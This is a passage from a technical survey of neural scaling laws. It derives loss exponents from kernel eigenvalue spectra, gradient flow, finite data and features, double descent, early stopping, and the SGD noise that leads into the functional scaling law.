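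For data with two directions, z₁ with variance 1 and z₂ with variance 0.25, and a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 10, the eigenvalues relative to the constant mode are 0.1 for z₁, 0.025 for z₂, 0.01 for the quadratic in z₁, 0.0025 for z₁z₂, 0.001 for the cubic in z₁ and 0.000625 for the quadratic in z₂. Kernel regression therefore learns the cubic in the high-variance direction before the simpler quadratic in the low-variance one.

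Karkada and colleagues prove that the formula holds for Gaussian data in the limit of a very wide Gaussian kernel, and for kernels that are functions of x·x' whose coefficients c_ℓ decrease very quickly. For other data it is a hypothesis, which they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. They found that it closely matches eigenvalues and eigenfunctions computed directly on image data sets.

To predict a learning curve, they also need the target's coefficients, which they estimate from labelled examples. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the Hermite polynomials overlap slightly and a naive estimate counts some of the target twice. To avoid this, they remove the overlap one polynomial at a time. They then put the eigenvalues and coefficients into existing formulas for the test error of kernel regression on finite data. The predicted curves matched experiments on CIFAR-5m (synthetic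 images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they also predicted how many examples the student needs, including the constant factor that a scaling exponent leaves out.

The method fails if the kernel is too narrow for the data. With the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, it also becomes less accurate when a few directions hold most of the variance. For those two kernels, the predicted eigenvalues eventually grow with the degree ℓ, so Karkada and colleagues stop the series at a degree between 5 and 10. The predictions also get worse as the data get simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, because simpler data are less Gaussian.

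Because every kernel of this kind has the same approximate eigenfunctions, the result may also explain why Spigler and colleagues saw the same exponents with Gaussian and Laplace kernels, a question they left open. The match need not be exact, because the order of the modes still depends on the c_ℓ.

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvalues are informative about networks that learn features. They trained three-layer ReLU networks on fresh data, each on a single Hermite polynomial target, and recorded the training time (learning rate times number of steps) needed to reduce the squared error to 0.1. On both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m, this time was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2). In a lazy network it would be proportional to 1/λ, so a target with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller would take 100 times as long, but these networks took only about 10 times as long. The kernel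 correctly predicted the order of learning but not the speeds, which partially supports the hypothesis that feature-learning networks resemble kernel regression.

The test-error formulas work for any list of eigenvalues and coefficients, so this calculation doesn't require a power law. That is useful because, as Cui and colleagues point out, there is no firm reason to expect power laws in real data. When Spigler and colleagues used Gaussian kernels for both teacher and student, the test error fell exponentially with the number of examples, which no finite β can describe. A spectrum can also bend, in which case the measured β depends on which modes are included in the fit, and the predicted slope of the loss is right only while the student is learning those modes.

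### Exponents from the statistics of language

Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and no known fixed kernel does this well. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derive the data exponent of such models from two properties of the text, without using a kernel.

One property is the conditional entropy, the lowest loss that any model can reach when it predicts a token from the previous n. It approaches its floor as n^(−γ). The other is the correlation between tokens n places apart, which falls as n^(−ω). (Cagnetta and colleagues write β for ω, but it has nothing to do with a kernel's eigenvalues.) In a text of P tokens, sampling noise in the measured correlations is of order P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance n* at which n*^(−ω)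 equals this noise. That gives n* ~ P^(1/(2ω)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is about n*^(−γ), or

loss − floor ~ P^(−γ/(2ω))

| Text | γ | ω | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The fitted exponents agreed with the predictions within error bars over most of the measured range for TinyStories and all of it for WikiText. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but it depends on trained models because counting word sequences cannot give γ at these lengths. The team instead estimated γ from the losses of the models trained on the most data, and several architectures gave consistent values.

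They expect the formula to fail for kernel methods, because the input gets longer as the distance n* grows, and a student with fixed features would need far too much data to learn what lies within that distance. One could still choose s and β to give kernel regression an exponent of 0.185, but those values would fit the curve without explaining it, since the exponent in a transformer comes from how far back it can usefully read. Their experiments reach distances of a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the formula holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

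## Learning the target under gradient descent without noise

The loss of kernel regression is easiest to calculate when the student follows the exact gradient of the population risk. Real training cannot do this, because the exact gradient requires unlimited data and SGD's estimate of it is noisy. The noiseless case shows how fast the student could learn the target if gradient noise did not slow it down. Label noise makes no difference here, because it only adds a constant to the population risk and so does not affect the gradient.

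### One mode at a time

The excess risk is ½ Σ_j λ_j (v_j − θ*_j)², and its derivative with respect to the weight v_j is λ_j (v_j − θ*_j). Under gradient flow, each weight therefore follows its own equation:

dv_j/dt = −λ_j (v_j − θ*_j), with solution v_j(t) = θ*_j (1 − e^(−λ_j t))

The error in each weight decays exponentially at the rate λ_j, regardless of the other weights. Putting the solution back into the excess risk gives

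excess risk = ½ Σ_j λ_j |θ*_j|² e^(−2λ_j t)

where the 2 appears because the risk squares the error.

Gradient descent with a finite learning rate η multiplies the error of mode j by 1 − ηλ_j at each step, a factor close to e^(−ηλ_j) when ηλ_j is small. The time t is then the running sum of the learning rates, called intrinsic time. Fifty steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 500 steps at 0.01 both bring the student to t = 5.

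In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 and both teacher weights are 1, so the excess risk is ½ (e^(−2t) + 0.01 e^(−0.02t)). At t = 5 the student's weights are 0.993 and 0.049. The excess risk has fallen from 0.505 to about 0.0045, of which the first mode contributes only 0.00002. The remaining risk takes about another 35 units of time to halve.

If the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ₁, the factor 1 − ηλ₁ drops below −1 and the first weight's error grows at every step. The limit here is η = 2, and even at that rate the second weight's error shrinks by only 2 percent per step.

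### How exponentials add up to a power law

With many modes, the sum of exponentials can fall as a power of t. Mode j has hardly changed while t is much smaller than 1/λ_j, and its error has almost vanished once t is much larger. Since λ_j ~ j^(−β), the modes learned by time t are roughly those with j < t^(1/β). The remaining risk is roughly the sum over the other modes, which is about (t^(1/β))^(−sβ) = t^(−s) by the source condition.

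Replacing the sum by an integral gives the constant as well. Take λ_j = j^(−β) and λ_j|θ*_j|² = j^(−(1+sβ)), and change variables to u = j^(−β). The sum becomes

(1/β) ∫₀¹ u^(s−1) e^(−2ut) du

The further substitution w = 2ut turns this into (2t)^(−s)/β times the integral of w^(s−1) e^(−w) from 0 to 2t. For large t, that integral approaches a constant, the gamma function Γ(s), so

excess risk ≈ (Γ(s)/2β) (2t)^(−s)

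The capacity exponent β affects only the constant. A noiseless loss curve can therefore reveal s, but its slope contains no information about β.

Replacing the exponential with another learning curve still gives t^(−s), with a different constant, as long as the curve depends only on the product λ_j t and falls from 1 to 0 quickly enough. Li and colleagues, who treat each eigenfunction as a separate sub-task, expect power laws to hold under such changes but leave the question open. The exponent does change if the curve depends on the eigenvalue in a different way. In *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the moving-boundary argument to RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A mode then takes a time of about λ_j^(−1/2) to learn, which leads to t^(−2s).

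*Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2021) derives the exponents theoretically for lazy ReLU networks with one hidden layer and d-dimensional inputs, where β = 1 + 1/d. If the target is 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, as in a simple classification problem, then s = 1/(d+1). If the target comes from a wide ReLU network with random weights, it is smoother, and s = 3/(d+1). With two-dimensional inputs, halving the loss takes eight times as much training for the first target and twice as much for the second. With four-dimensional inputs, the factors are 32 and about 3. Velikanov and Yarotsky's numerical loss curves, for a network of width 3,000 and 10,000 data points, followed these predictions.

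*Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (2022) shows that, in this model, if the loss of gradient descent at a constant learning rate follows a power law, then the amount of the target in modes with eigenvalues below λ also follows a power law as λ shrinks. That amount depends on both the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, so the eigenvalues alone need not follow a power law. A calculation in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) gives a loss of about t^(−1), apart from a logarithmic factor, for a spectrum that falls exponentially.

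The inference is even weaker for language models. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) attributes a loss that falls as t^(−1/3) to the combination of the cross-entropy loss and the softmax function, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities. This mechanism requires only that the correct probabilities be concentrated on a few tokens, not that the data follow a power law. A straight line on a log-log plot of training loss could therefore have at least two explanations.

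### A student with M features

Suppose the student keeps only the M features with the largest eigenvalues, which Li and colleagues call the top-M case. It learns those modes exactly as before and never learns the others. Its excess risk can't fall below

½ Σ_(j>M) λ_j |θ*_j|² ≈ M^(−sβ)/(2sβ)

The slowest retained mode has eigenvalue M^(−β), so training reaches this floor at a time of about M^β. Setting t^(−s) equal to M^(−sβ) gives the same time.

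Take s = 0.5 and β = 4, a hard task by Li and colleagues' definition. The risk falls as t^(−1/2) and the floor as M^(−2). Evaluating the sums directly gives these excess risks:

| Intrinsic time | M = 10 | M = 20 | Unlimited M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0157 | 0.0157 | 0.0157 |
| 400 | 0.0079 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| 1,600 | 0.0041 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 160,000 | 0.0023 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

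Quadrupling the training time halves the excess risk until it nears its floor. Doubling M from 10 to 20 lowers the floor by a factor of 3.8, and this factor approaches 4 as M grows. Doubling M also multiplies the time needed to reach the floor by 16, from 10,000 to 160,000. At those times, each student is within 5 percent of its floor. The extra features make almost no difference before t = 400, so a wider student helps only if it trains for longer.

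The exponent of the floor, sβ, is a property of the target, while the time M^β depends on the kernel. For the same target, a kernel with the same eigenfunctions but β = 2 would have s = 1. With ten features, it would approach the same floor at a time of about 100 instead of 10,000.

A real network cannot select the best features. To model this, theorists give the student M features, each a combination of all the teacher's features with random, normally distributed coefficients. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) chose this set-up in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* because the tangent features of a finite network are mixtures of the infinitely wide network's features. The true mixture is complicated and generally unknown, so they replaced it with a random one.

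Random features are almost as good as the best ones if the target is not too easy. Li and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of the random student's kernel are within constant factors of λ₁ to λ_M, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in M. For s ≤ 1, they prove that the loss still falls as t^(−s) to a floor of M^(−sβ). *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* also proves this floor for teachers whose weights all have the same typical size. In its simulations of one-pass SGD, the fitted width exponents were 0.54 and 1.07, against predictions of 0.5 and 1.

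For targets with s > 1, the random student does worse than the top-M student, a possibility that Li and colleagues raise but do not analyse. Each random feature mixes the leading modes with the tail, so the random student cannot fit even the first mode perfectly. In the two-feature example, a student whose only feature is x₁ + x₂ cannot reproduce the target x₁, and its best fit leaves an excess risk of about 0.005, half the second eigenvalue. With M random features, the error left on a leading mode is of order M^(−β), roughly the size of the (M+1)th eigenvalue. When s > 1, this is larger than the top-M student's error from omitting the tail, which is of order M^(−sβ), so the random student's error floor falls only as M^(−β) however large s is.

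Early in training, the gap between the random student and an infinitely wide one in Bordelon and colleagues' model shrinks as 1/M as the width M grows, whatever the task. Later in training, the exponent depends on the task. A scaling experiment that stops too soon could measure the early exponent instead of the later one.

### The order of learning

Gradient descent learns the modes with large eigenvalues first, a tendency called spectral bias. The term also often refers to networks learning low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. The two meanings agree for many common kernels, because their eigenfunctions are waves whose eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises.

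Gradient descent learns the modes in order of decreasing eigenvalue, regardless of the size of the target's coefficients. If the second teacher weight in the two-feature example is raised from 1 to 10, each mode contributes 0.5 to the initial excess risk of 1. The risk falls to 0.49 by t = 2, then plateaus and is still 0.41 at t = 10, because the second mode is learned 100 times more slowly than the first.

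The loss plateaus only when there are gaps between eigenvalues. With λ_j = j^(−4), the first mode learns 16 times faster than the second, but the tenth learns only about 1.5 times faster than the eleventh. The later drops in the loss therefore overlap, and the total loss looks smooth.

A skill can still appear suddenly on a smooth loss curve. Suppose a test depends only on the tenth mode in the worked case. That mode supplies less than 0.1 percent of the initial excess risk, so its progress is invisible in the total. If passing requires the weight to be within 10 percent of its correct value, the student fails until t is about 23,000 and passes from then on. The weight itself rises smoothly, fastest at the start and then more slowly, so the jump comes from the pass mark. Plotting against the logarithm of time also makes the rise look sharper, since most of it happens late in a run that spans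 many powers of ten.

Trained networks do show an order of learning, though not always this one. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) studied networks that generate images by removing noise in stages. They tracked the variance of the generated images along each principal direction of the training data. Each variance followed an S-shaped curve to its target value, and the directions with the largest target variances reached their targets first. For directions whose variance had to grow, the time taken was proportional to the target variance to the power −0.48, so a direction with 100 times less variance took about nine times as long. These variances are not eigenvalues of the network's NTK, so the exponent is not a direct test of the kernel formula, but it resembles the λ^(−1/2) that Karkada and colleagues measured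 in feature-learning networks.

The S-shape is a more informative difference because a weight in kernel regression has no slow start. A real delay followed by acceleration therefore suggests that the kernel is changing. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) attributes staircase-shaped loss curves to an evolving kernel, but its prediction for the overall slope of the staircase depends on assumptions it does not verify.

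There are also rival explanations of the order in which networks learn. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on why researchers should study training dynamics, networks trained by SGD first learn differences between class averages, then covariances, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models learn early which token tends to follow which. The essay notes that neither this bias nor spectral bias is a simple generalisation of the other, and that both might come from a preference for patterns that occur often. A kernel could produce the same order if frequent patterns had large eigenvalues, so the order alone does not distinguish between the explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the spectral mechanism does not imply that a language model literally learns one eigenfunction at a time.

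### Where the power law fails

The power law holds for times between about 1 and M^β. As t approaches zero, the formula grows without limit, but the true excess risk starts at a finite value (0.60 in the worked case). At t = 0.01 the formula gives 1.57 and the true value is 0.59, but by t = 1 the two agree to within 3 percent. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using (1 + t)^(−s). When Wang and colleagues fitted a similar formula to small language models, they replaced the 1 with an adjustable constant and left out the first 2,000 steps, when the learning rate was still warming up.

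At the other end, the curve flattens gradually as it nears the floor, so a fit there can underestimate the exponent. For the student with ten features, a straight line through the points at t = 1,600 and t = 10,000 gives an exponent of 0.3 when the true s is 0.5. The usable range may also be short. With ten features, it covers a factor of 10,000 in time if β = 4, but only a factor of 16 if β = 1.2.

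If the target depends on a few dominant modes, the loss may not follow a power law. In the original two-feature example, the loss after t = 5 is a single exponential, and its slope on a log-log plot keeps steepening, from −1 at t = 50 to −2 at t = 100. If the target also has a long tail of weaker modes, the power law appears only in the loss that remains after the student has learned the dominant ones.

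## Training repeatedly on a fixed data set

Often the student has only P examples and trains on them many times, so its training loss stops being a reliable estimate of its loss on new data.

Under gradient flow on the average loss over the P examples, the training loss falls to zero if their kernel matrix has an inverse. If the labels are noisy, the student fits the noise too. Every update adds multiples of the feature lists φ(x_i) to the weights, so the weights are always a combination of these P lists, and the student never learns any part of θ* outside their span. The test loss therefore levels off when the labels are clean. When they are noisy, it usually falls and then rises.

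### The test loss at the end of training

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan calculated where the test loss ends up, averaged over random data sets. Their student minimises

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + δ Σ_j v_j²

where the ridge δ penalises large weights. Gradient descent from zero weights, run to the end without weight decay, gives the δ → 0 solution. For clean labels, the result is

excess risk = 1/(1 − γ) × ½ Σ_j λ_j |θ*_j|² (κ/(κ + Pλ_j))²

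with

κ = δ + Σ_j κλ_j/(κ + Pλ_j) and γ = (1/P) Σ_j (Pλ_j/(κ + Pλ_j))²

κ appears on both sides of its equation, which is solved numerically. One derivation of the formula starts with how the solution changes when one example is added. The exact change is a fraction, whose numerator and denominator are averaged separately. Treating P as a continuous number then gives a differential equation, and solving it gives the formula. The replica method, a technique from the physics of spin glasses, gives the same answer. Both derivations are approximate, so the formula estimates the average loss and is not a guaranteed bound. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) gives an expression that applies to any kernel and data distribution.

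Pλ_j/(κ + Pλ_j) is the fraction of the teacher's weight on mode j that the student learns on average. Without a ridge, the equation for κ makes these fractions add up to exactly P, so each example adds one mode's worth of learning, spread over many modes. With β = 2 and P = 100, the student learns 98 percent of mode 10, half of mode 64 and 9 percent of mode 200.

Without a ridge, κ is the average squared distance between a new input's feature vector and the closest linear combination of the training inputs' feature vectors. It shrinks as the training data cover more of the feature space. The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because features that are uncorrelated over all inputs are slightly correlated over any sample of P inputs, so an error in one mode adds to the error in the others.

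For power-law eigenvalues, the index of the half-learned mode is proportional to P, so the loss falls as P^(−sβ), or as P^(−2β) if s exceeds 2. This supports the rule of thumb used by Spigler and colleagues that a model learns roughly the first P modes from P clean examples. A ridge that stays fixed as P grows slows the decay to P^(−s) for s below 2. With β = 2 and s = 0.5, 100 times as much data divides the loss by 100 without the ridge but only by 10 with it.

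Label noise changes the picture. It follows from the label-noise calculation of Kramp and colleagues that

population risk = (½ Σ_j λ_j |θ*_j|² (κ/(κ + Pλ_j))² + σ²/2) / (1 − γ)

For power-law eigenvalues and no ridge, γ tends to 1 − 1/β, so the denominator tends to 1/β. The test error of a student that fits its training labels exactly therefore levels off at β times the noise floor as the data set grows. That is 20 percent above the floor for β = 1.2 and twice the floor for β = 2.

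The training loss is (δ/κ)² times the population risk, because the student's error on a training example is about δ/κ times what it would have been had the student not trained on that example. As the ridge shrinks, the training loss goes to zero and carries no information about the test loss.

### Double descent

If the student has a finite number of features M, the formula predicts a peak in the test loss at P = M. The simplest case has M equal eigenvalues and no ridge. For P below M, the student learns a fraction P/M of every mode, and γ = P/M. For P above M, it can learn every mode, κ is zero, and γ = M/P. As P approaches M from either side, γ approaches 1 and the population risk grows without limit.

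Take M = 100, an initial excess risk of 0.5 and a noise floor of 0.05:

| Examples P | Population risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 5.0 |
| 110 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.10 |

Increasing the training set from 70 to 99 examples makes the student much worse. At P = M, exactly one set of weights fits every label, and those weights can be huge in directions where the training inputs barely vary. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest. With more examples, the student can't fit all the noise and averages it out instead.

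Researchers call this pattern double descent. It also appears when the data set is fixed and the student grows past M = P. It can occur without label noise, because any part of the teacher that the student's features cannot represent acts like noise. A kernel with infinitely many power-law eigenvalues has no peak, since γ stays at about 1 − 1/β. A ridge also keeps γ below 1 and flattens the peak.

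### Tests on kernels and on finite networks

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan tested their formula on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. For kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs, including the NTK of a fully connected network, the eigenfunctions on the sphere are spherical harmonics, grouped by polynomial degree, and all harmonics in a group share an eigenvalue. In high dimensions, the formula predicts that the student learns in stages. With P = a·d^ℓ examples, it has learned every degree below ℓ and nothing above ℓ, and its error on degree ℓ falls as 1/a². In simulations with NTKs, the error on each degree began to fall when P reached roughly the number of harmonics of that degree. With a Gaussian kernel on 20-dimensional normal data, the error dropped sharply at P = 20 and P = 210, the numbers of modes in the kernel's first two groups, but adding a ridge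 smoothed these drops away.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan then trained real networks by stochastic gradient descent, and compared their test errors with the curves for the infinite-width NTK:

| Network | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 10,000 hidden units | harmonics of a single degree, 30 dimensions | lower degrees needed less data, as predicted |
| 4 layers, 500 units per hidden layer | harmonics of a single degree | degree 2 learned only beyond 200 examples, degree 4 not at all in the range tested |
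| 2 layers, 8,000 hidden units | a random two-layer ReLU network, 25 dimensions | total error matched the prediction |

The results are averages over 25 trials with 1,000 test points each. The match at 500 units is the most informative, since that width is far from infinite. But all these networks used the NTK parametrisation, which favours lazy training. The experiments therefore support the exact correspondence with kernel regression but do not test whether networks that learn features behave the same way.

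They also used 8,000 MNIST images, with the NTK of a three-layer network. The formula's predictions matched the results of both kernel regression and a trained network. For this test, they computed the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from all 8,000 images, including those the student had not trained on. This is a fair check of the formula, but someone with only the training images would have to estimate the eigenvalues and coefficients.

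### How locality reduces the data a student needs

The finite-sample formula can also show which features of an architecture matter. Convolutional networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, using the same filters on every patch. Favero and colleagues asked which of these two properties reduces the amount of training data needed. Their teacher is a sum of random functions, each depending on one patch of the input. Their student uses a sum of patch kernels, like the NTK of a convolutional network with one hidden layer. They compare students with and without filters shared across patches.

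Let the student's patches have q coordinates, and let a be an exponent for the smoothness of the teacher's functions (a larger than 2n means that they have at least n derivatives). If the teacher's patches are no larger than the student's, and its functions are not too smooth for the student's kernel, the test loss falls as

P^(−a/q)

so sβ = a/q. The student's modes are waves over a patch, and about k^q of them have a frequency below k. P examples therefore reach frequencies up to about P^(1/q). The part of the target above frequency k is of order k^(−a), which gives the exponent. The dimension of the whole input has dropped out.

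With a = 1 and nine-dimensional inputs, a student with patches of three coordinates needs 1,000 times as much data to cut its loss by a factor of ten, while a fully connected student (q = 9) needs a billion times as much. The teacher's patch size doesn't affect the exponent, because a kernel cannot adapt to a target that depends on fewer coordinates than the kernel's patches contain. If the student's patches are smaller than the teacher's, the loss levels off. Sharing filters doesn't change the exponent, but it divides the number of examples needed by the number of patches.

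Simulations matched the predicted exponents with only hundreds to thousands of examples, even on data that violated the theory's assumptions. On CIFAR-10, local kernels with smaller filters had steeper learning curves. The theory leaves out depth, although real images have small features nested inside larger ones.

### Stopping early

The formulas so far describe a student at the end of its training. Li, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay*, proved a formula for a student that stops earlier. For gradient flow on the average loss over P examples, it gives

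excess risk ≈ ½ Σ_j λ_j |θ*_j|² e^(−2λ_j t) + (σ²/2P) Σ_j (1 − e^(−λ_j t))²

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as P grows, as long as t grows more slowly than P^β. The left-hand sum is the loss under the exact gradient, which falls as t^(−s). The right-hand sum is the loss added by fitting label noise. The student has learned about t^(1/β) modes, and each adds about σ²/2P.

Take β = 2, s = 0.5, 10,000 examples and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5:

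| Intrinsic time | Unlearned target | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| 24,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0130 | 0.013 |

Training for about 40 times the optimal time triples the excess risk. For a student trained until it fits every label, the end-of-training formula gives an excess risk near 0.125, about 30 times the best value. Li, Gan and colleagues also proved that for training times of order P^β or longer, the excess risk is at least of order σ²/(ln P)⁴, which hardly falls as data is added. Their result assumes inputs of fixed dimension, and they note that a student that fits the labels exactly can generalise well when the dimension grows with the number of examples.

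Setting the two parts of the loss equal gives a best stopping time that grows as P^(β/(sβ+1)) and a loss that falls as P^(−sβ/(sβ+1)). With β = 2 and s = 0.5, the loss falls as P^(−1/2), compared with P^(−1) for clean labels. Kernel regression with the best ridge reaches the same exponent only while s is at most 2. For smoother targets (s > 2), its loss falls only as P^(−2β/(2β+1)), while the exponent for early-stopped gradient descent keeps improving as s increases.

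These exponents may be more dependable for noisy labels than for clean ones. Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky (2024), in *Generalization error of spectral algorithms*, derived the loss for a family of methods that includes ridge regression and gradient descent, under two models of the data. They conjecture that with noisy labels the loss depends only on the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, but that with clean labels it also depends on other details of the data.

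### Memory and effective noise

Li, Gan and colleagues' formula treats the modes as independent, which works while the student has learned far fewer than P of them. Later, small correlations between features in the training set couple the modes. Kramp and colleagues account for this coupling using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the influence of the other modes on each mode with its average. If the features are normally distributed, the method becomes exact as the numbers of features and examples grow.

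Their student trains on the sum of the losses, with weight decay of strength δ and random noise of temperature T added to the updates. (This is Langevin noise, which has the same strength throughout training, unlike the gradient noise of one-pass SGD.) Write Δ_j = θ*_j − v_j for the error in weight j. The theory gives

dΔ_j/dt = −Pλ_j ∫₀ᵗ m(t − t') Δ_j(t') dt' + δ v_j + ξ_j(t)

Each mode has its own equation, but all of them share the memory function m and the statistics of the effective noise ξ_j.

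With unlimited data, m would be a spike at zero elapsed time, and mode j would decay at the rate Pλ_j. With limited data, m also has a tail with a negative integral, so past errors reduce the current gradient on the weight. This happens because the gradient is computed from errors on the training examples, which the student has already reduced more than its errors elsewhere. By the end of training, the integral of m has fallen from 1 to δ/κ, the same ratio that relates training errors to test errors. Because m depends on all the modes, the slow modes also slow down the fast ones.

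The effective noise on mode j combines the Langevin noise with a term proportional to Pλ_j times the student's test error, because errors in all the other modes act as noise on that mode. Label noise adds another term, which is initially constant in time because the same label errors affect the weight updates at every step.

The test error then splits into bias and variance. The bias comes from the average error in each weight and falls throughout training, while the variance comes from the fluctuations around that average and grows. In simulations with β = 1.5, 100 features and 100 examples, averaged over 100,000 random data sets, the test error fell to a minimum and then rose, as the theory predicted. Stronger weight decay limited the rise but hardly moved the minimum. The late rise is unusually steep here because P = M, which is where double descent peaks.

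If we ignore the memory and keep only the Langevin noise, we can find the best stopping time by hand. At time t, the bias of mode j is changing at the rate −Pλ_j² e^(−2Pλ_j t) and its variance at the rate +Tλ_j e^(−2Pλ_j t), for teacher weights of typical size 1. Training a mode further is therefore worthwhile only while Pλ_j is larger than T. Adding up the modes and setting the total rate to zero gives

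t* = (1 − 1/β) / (2T)

The calculated time t* does not depend on the number of examples P or the number of features, and simulations at several temperatures agreed with it. It can be independent of P because the loss here is a sum over examples, so more data makes every mode learn faster. In intrinsic time, the best stopping point is Pt*, which grows in proportion to P. The loss at that point falls as (P/T)^(−(1 − 1/β)), so halving the temperature lowers it as much as doubling the data. Li, Gan and colleagues' formula for label noise gives the same two exponents at s = 1 − 1/β, the value for teacher weights of equal size. The hand calculation is only a guide to the scaling, since Kramp and colleagues found that the number of features noticeably affects the minimum loss.

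### Limited data and limited features together

In the model of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, the student has M random mixtures of the teacher's features, so data and model size can both limit it. There is no weight decay. They describe training by two response functions, which measure how strongly a small disturbance at one time affects the student later. At frequency ω, which corresponds to a time scale of about 1/ω, these are

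R_data = 1 − n/P and R_model = 1 − n/M

where n = Σ_j λ_j R_data R_model / (iω + λ_j R_data R_model) is roughly the number of modes the student learns on that time scale. The student's pull towards mode j is λ_j R_data R_model, so it weakens as n approaches either P or M. Examples and features play symmetrical roles. With unlimited features, R_model = 1, and the equation for R_data becomes the one that Kramp and colleagues' memory function satisfies without weight decay, once time is rescaled by P. The two theories therefore describe the same slowdown. Kramp and colleagues add Langevin noise and weight decay, and Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan add a limit on model size.

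When only one resource is scarce, the loss above the noise floor falls as follows, for s up to 2:

| Scarce resource | Modes learned | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training time t | t^(1/β) | t^(−s) |
| Examples P | P | P^(−sβ) |
| Features M | M | M^(−sβ) |

Doubling the number of modes learned takes twice the examples or twice the features, but 2^β times the training time. This difference determines how best to divide a compute budget between training time and model size. For residual networks classifying CIFAR-5M images as animate or inanimate, the initial NTK had β of about 2 and sβ of about 0.15. In the lazy regime, halving the loss would take about 100 times as much data or about 10,000 times as much training time. Networks that learned features improved faster with computation than these exponents imply.

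The theory also gives the gap between test and training loss throughout training. Each training example moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on that same example, and the gap is the accumulated effect of these updates. Early in training the gap is of order 1/P, whatever the task. It then grows, and with more data it takes longer to become noticeable. In a simulation with 128 examples and β = 1.25, wider students learned faster, but their test losses levelled off at a value set by the data. Students with fewer than 128 features could not reach zero training loss. For those with more, the training loss eventually fell exponentially while the test loss stayed constant.

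Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan saw a similar change in transformers trained on Wikipedia text. With 100 million tokens and no repetition, wider models always had a lower test loss. With 5 million tokens, which the models were trained on repeatedly, some wider models overfitted and did worse than narrower ones.

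## Gradient noise and the functional scaling law

The noisy gradients in one-pass SGD keep moving the student's weights away from the teacher's, even though there is no fixed training set to overfit. How much this raises the loss depends on the learning rate and batch size at every earlier step. Li and colleagues derived a formula, the functional scaling law (FSL), that gives the excess risk throughout training for any schedule of learning rates and batch sizes, up to constant factors. It is called functional because its input is a function, the schedule, whereas the Chinchilla law takes only model size and data size and gives only the final loss.

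### From SGD steps to a continuous path

The SGD step is

v_{k+1} = v_k − η_k (∇R(v_k) + ξ_k)

where the gradient noise ξ_k has mean zero. Write Σ(v) for the covariance matrix of the noise in the gradient from a single example. Its diagonal entry Σ_jj is the variance of the noise on weight j. Averaging over a batch of B independent examples divides the covariance by B.

Li and colleagues replace the steps by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a continuous path that drifts smoothly and also jitters at random. The jitter comes from Brownian motion W, whose change over a short time dτ is a normally distributed vector with variance dτ in each direction. They assume that the gradient noise is normally distributed too, choose a small time step h, write φ = η/h, and obtain

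dv = −φ ∇R(v) dτ + φ √(h Σ(v)/B) dW

To check this, let time advance by dτ = h, which corresponds to one SGD step. The drift moves the weights by −φh∇R = −η∇R, and the random term has covariance φ² × (h/B)Σ × h = η²Σ/B. An SGD step has the same mean and covariance.

If the number of weights is fixed and η shrinks, the noise vanishes and only gradient flow remains, so the SDE is not the limit of SGD for small learning rates. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022) shows that a limit with noise exists if the number of dimensions grows instead. Li and colleagues proved their law for the SDE and used simulations to check that it also describes SGD.

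### Intrinsic time

In the equation above, the learning rate multiplies both the drift and the noise. Li and colleagues separate the two by measuring training in intrinsic time, t = ∫ φ dτ, which for SGD is the running sum of the learning rates. In terms of t, the equation becomes

dv = −∇R(v) dt + √(γ(t) Σ(v)) dW, with γ = η/B

One SGD step now takes time dt = η. It moves the weights by −η∇R and adds noise with covariance γΣ × η = η²Σ/B, as before.

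The drift no longer depends on the learning rate. Without noise, the student would follow the same path under every schedule, and the learning rate would only set its speed. The noiseless results, including the t^(−s) decay, therefore carry over unchanged. The schedule affects the loss only through the total intrinsic time and γ, the amount of noise per unit of intrinsic time.

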